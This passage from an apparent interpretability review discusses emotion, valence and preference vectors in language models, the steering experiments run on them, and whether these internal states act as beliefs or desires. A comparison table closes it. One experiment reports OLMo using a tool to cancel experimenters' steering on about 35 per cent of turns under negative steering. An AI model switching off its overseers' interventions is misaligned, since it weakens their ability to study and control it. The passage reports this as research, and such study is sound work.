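Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found vectors for 171 emotion concepts, such as fear and contentment, in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. A model writes short stories whose characters feel an emotion without naming it, and the researchers average the activations for each emotion and remove whatever also varies in neutral text. The main difference among Claude's vectors ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions and correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings.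 Steering with the vectors changed which options Claude preferred.

Van der Ben and colleagues found a similar scale in two small open models, with correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83, but did not test whether it affected behaviour. In one of them, Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation peaked at layer 16 and was close to zero a few layers later, so claims about these vectors need to specify the layer.

Since the vectors come from stories, a high coordinate for fear could just describe a character as afraid, and would be false if the character were calm. This is compatible with the coordinate's effect on choice, because reading about a terrified visitor can put people off a hotel without making them afraid. An effect on preferences is therefore consistent with either interpretation, and doesn't show whether one coordinate has both directions of fit.

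In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) ran an experiment that gives more evidence about what such a state represents. They built a vector from passages about good states, such as relief, and bad ones, such as dread. A model then "visited" two zones with meaningless names like K7 and M2 and wrote about each without steering. They ran the same text through the model again, steering only during the passages about one zone, and turned the steering off before asking the model where it wanted to continue.

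The words were identical in every condition, so steering could affect the choice only through the keys and values the network had stored. In five of seven models, positive steering made the model favour the steered zone and negative steering made it favour the other. Gemma-3-27B, where the preference vector works well, was one of the two models without a robust effect.

When the researchers asked which zone the model would rather *avoid*, the effect reversed, so the stored state doesn't just trigger the name of a zone. But a desire to be in K7 would produce the same reversal, since someone who wants to be there won't name it as the place to avoid. A test that separates a belief that K7 is good from a desire to go there would have to give the model a reason to pick the worse zone, such as a request to inspect whichever one needs improving.

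Other results favour interpreting the state as a belief. In three models, steering had about the same effect on the choice when the passages described visits by a woman called Maya instead of by the model. Steering also changed the models' predictions of what Sam, who had never been to either zone, would choose, at least as much as it changed their own choices. If steering had only made the model want to go to K7, the model would have had no reason to expect Sam to go there. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the state mainly becomes a value of the zone, which anyone choosing can use. But the models may have been projecting their own desires onto Sam.

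Berg and Kaiser's comparison of copies of OLMo-2-32B saved at different stages of training also gives some evidence about how the state came to affect choice. The valence vector was almost the same in all the copies, but it had little effect on choice in the original network. Most of the effect appeared during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely. Training therefore seems to have connected an existing scale to the model's choices. On a functional account, this history could give the coordinate a function, but that function could be either to describe what is good or to bring it about.

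In a final experiment, OLMo could use a tool to cancel steering in its next reply. It did so on about 35 per cent of turns under strong negative steering, 7 per cent under random vectors and 4 to 5 per cent under positive steering. A state that makes a model avoid a zone in one setting and use a tool in another comes closer to passing the test of new means than anything in the other studies. But OLMo rarely used a tool to turn on positive steering, and a model writing gloomy text might use any tool called "reset".

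The table compares the four kinds of vector on the tests from earlier sections. "Partly" means a study ran a weaker version of the test or got a mixed result, and a dash means the evidence above leaves the question open.

| Test | Preference vector | Value axis | Valence vector | Emotion-concept vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the property in new cases | Passed in Gemma and Qwen | Passed | Not run | Passed |
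| Steering changes behaviour | Passed in Gemma, failed in Qwen | Passed for confidence and backtracking, failed for choosing a word | Passed in five of seven models | Passed |
| Follows evidence, including corrections | Partly: follows changes in the prompt | Partly: drops before backtracking | Not run | – |
| Can be wrong by an outside standard | No settled standard | Partly: lower for working code with ugly names | Not run | – |
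| Finds new means when the usual one fails | Not run | Not run | Partly, in OLMo | – |
| Stops once the goal is met | Not run | Not run | Not run | – |
| Combines with beliefs about means | Not run | Not run | Not run | – |
| Affects one outcome specifically | Partly: depends on the tokens steered | Partly: affects persistence, not choice | Partly: stronger than unrelated concepts | – |
| Changes answers as well as choices | Failed at the tasks' tokens in an early, weak test | Not run | Partly: changes predictions about others | – |
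| Effect reverses with the question or goal | Not run | Partly: question reversed | Partly: question reversed | – |
| Swapping only the coordinate between natural runs | Not run | Not run | Not run | – |
| Removing the direction changes behaviour | Failed | Not run | Not run | – |
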